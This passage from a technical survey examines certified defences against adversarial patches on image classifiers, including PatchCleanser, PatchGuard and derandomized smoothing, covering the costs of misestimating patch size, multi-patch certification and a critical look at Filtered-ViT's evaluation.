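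Underestimating the patch size by one pixel is enough to invalidate PatchCleanser's proof. The default masks for a 32×32 patch are 64 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 33, 66 and so on. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 extends to pixel 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and misses the patch's last column, the second starts at pixel 33 and misses its first column, and no other mask covers more of it. The proof requires at least one masked copy of the image with no trace of the patch, so it no longer holds, although one visible column may not be enough for a successful attack.

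Overestimating the patch size keeps the proof valid but reduces the number of images certified. PatchCleanser's check depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for a 64×64 patch gets 46.1% certified accuracy even if the real patch is 32×32, compared with 62.1% for the right estimate. Clean accuracy is almost the same with either estimate. An overestimate of this size is realistic for a camera that moves towards a sticker.

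Xiang and colleagues derived a tighter test for PatchGuard that recovers some of the certified accuracy lost when its windows are sized for a larger patch than the real one. The defender still removes a full-sized window from each class, but the attacker can erase the true class's evidence only from the smaller area that the patch touches. On ImageNette, with windows sized for 3% patches, the ordinary test certified 83.0% of images. Against 1% patches, the tighter test raised this to 87.1%, close to the 89.0% with correctly sized windows.

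Larger errors cost more, especially on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and real patch | Window sized for | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 1% | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| ImageNette, 1% | 4.5% | 94.6% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 6.2% | 83.3% | 52.8% |

The CIFAR-10 windows allow for a patch with 16 times the real area, so the 11-point loss is fairly modest. PatchCleanser loses about as much as PatchGuard on the ten-class ImageNette, where the two can be compared. Preparing for 3% patches instead of 1% lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy there from 97.5% to 95.3%. On the full ImageNet, the same overestimate lowers it more, from 66.4% to 59.0%.

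### Several patches at once

Against K patches, PatchCleanser needs combinations of K masks, so that at least one combination hides all the patches. Double masking treats each combination as a single mask and adds another combination in its second round, so the classifier must be right on the clean image under every set of 2K masks.

With 36 masks and two patches, there are 666 combinations of one or two masks, so the first round takes 666 passes instead of the 36 needed for one patch. Certifying an image requires checking every set of up to four masks, which amounts to 66,711 masked copies.

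The masks also hide more of the image. Four masks for 1% patches can hide 24% of it, whereas two masks for a 2% patch hide at most 16%. This probably explains much of the 17-point difference on ImageNet between two 1% squares and one 2% square. PatchCleanser's 45.8% against two patches is still higher than the 26.0% that PatchGuard certified against a single 2% patch.

Derandomized smoothing's counting argument also extends to several patches, because K patches can change at most K times as many votes as one. But the required lead soon becomes too large. Two 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 can change the votes of 16 of the 32 four-pixel-wide columns, which could turn a unanimous vote into a 16–16 tie, so only the class that wins every tie can be certified.

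For PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues suggest enlarging the window to contain all the patches, which works only if the patches are close together. The defender can instead remove the highest-scoring individual features for each class, wherever they are. For example, two 1% patches can corrupt up to 50 features of the 17-pixel BagNet, so the defender would remove the top 50. The upper bound on a wrong class stays the same, but the true class can lose its 50 strongest remaining features instead of only those in a single window, so fewer images get a certificate.

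Certificates against sparse attacks cover any set of k pixels, regardless of the shape or number of patches. For ten pixels, Chiang and colleagues certified 86.8% of MNIST images and 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images with interval bounds. Randomized ablation certified 29.2% on MNIST and 45.0% on CIFAR-10. Ten pixels is very few, however, compared with the roughly 500 in a single 1% patch on ImageNet.

### Filtered-ViT

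*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) addresses attacks with several patches by adding a filter to a vision transformer with derandomized smoothing. For each pixel, the filter finds a colour close to those of its neighbours, giving more weight to pixels that are similar, nearby or important to the network's attention. It uses windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and favours the result that fits its surroundings best. The defended model then ablates and classifies the filtered image.

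With four 1% patches on ImageNet, the paper reports 46.3% robust accuracy for Filtered-ViT and 31.2% for Smoothed ViT. The patches are always in the four corners of the image and come from LaVAN, an existing attack that optimizes their pixels step by step. The description of the attack does not mention optimizing the patches through the filter. This matters because gradient smoothing, another filter, failed once attackers took it into account.

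The paper proves no guarantee for several patches. Its formula for robust accuracy uses the vote margin from derandomized smoothing but counts only the copies that a single patch can touch. The reported clean accuracy also falls from 85.1% with one 1% patch to 79.8% with four, which is puzzling because clean images contain no patches. Perhaps both figures come from attacked images.

Placing the patches in the corners also makes the test easier for a column vote. Because the columns wrap around, the patches on the left and right are effectively adjacent. With 19-pixel columns, all four patches touch only 62 of the 224 columns. If the attacker spread the patches out, they could touch 160 columns, and no lead in the vote would be large enough for a certificate.

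The filter also causes a problem because it runs before ablation. A 7-pixel window can spread a patch's influence three pixels beyond each edge, which a proof could handle by treating the patch as six pixels wider. The attention weights are harder to handle if they come from a network that sees the whole image, because a patch in one corner can then change how the filter treats the rest of the image and may affect every ablated copy.

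Khanal and colleagues also tested the filter without attention, and robust accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%. A version without attention could therefore keep most of the measured benefit and still allow a proof, at least for one or two small patches.
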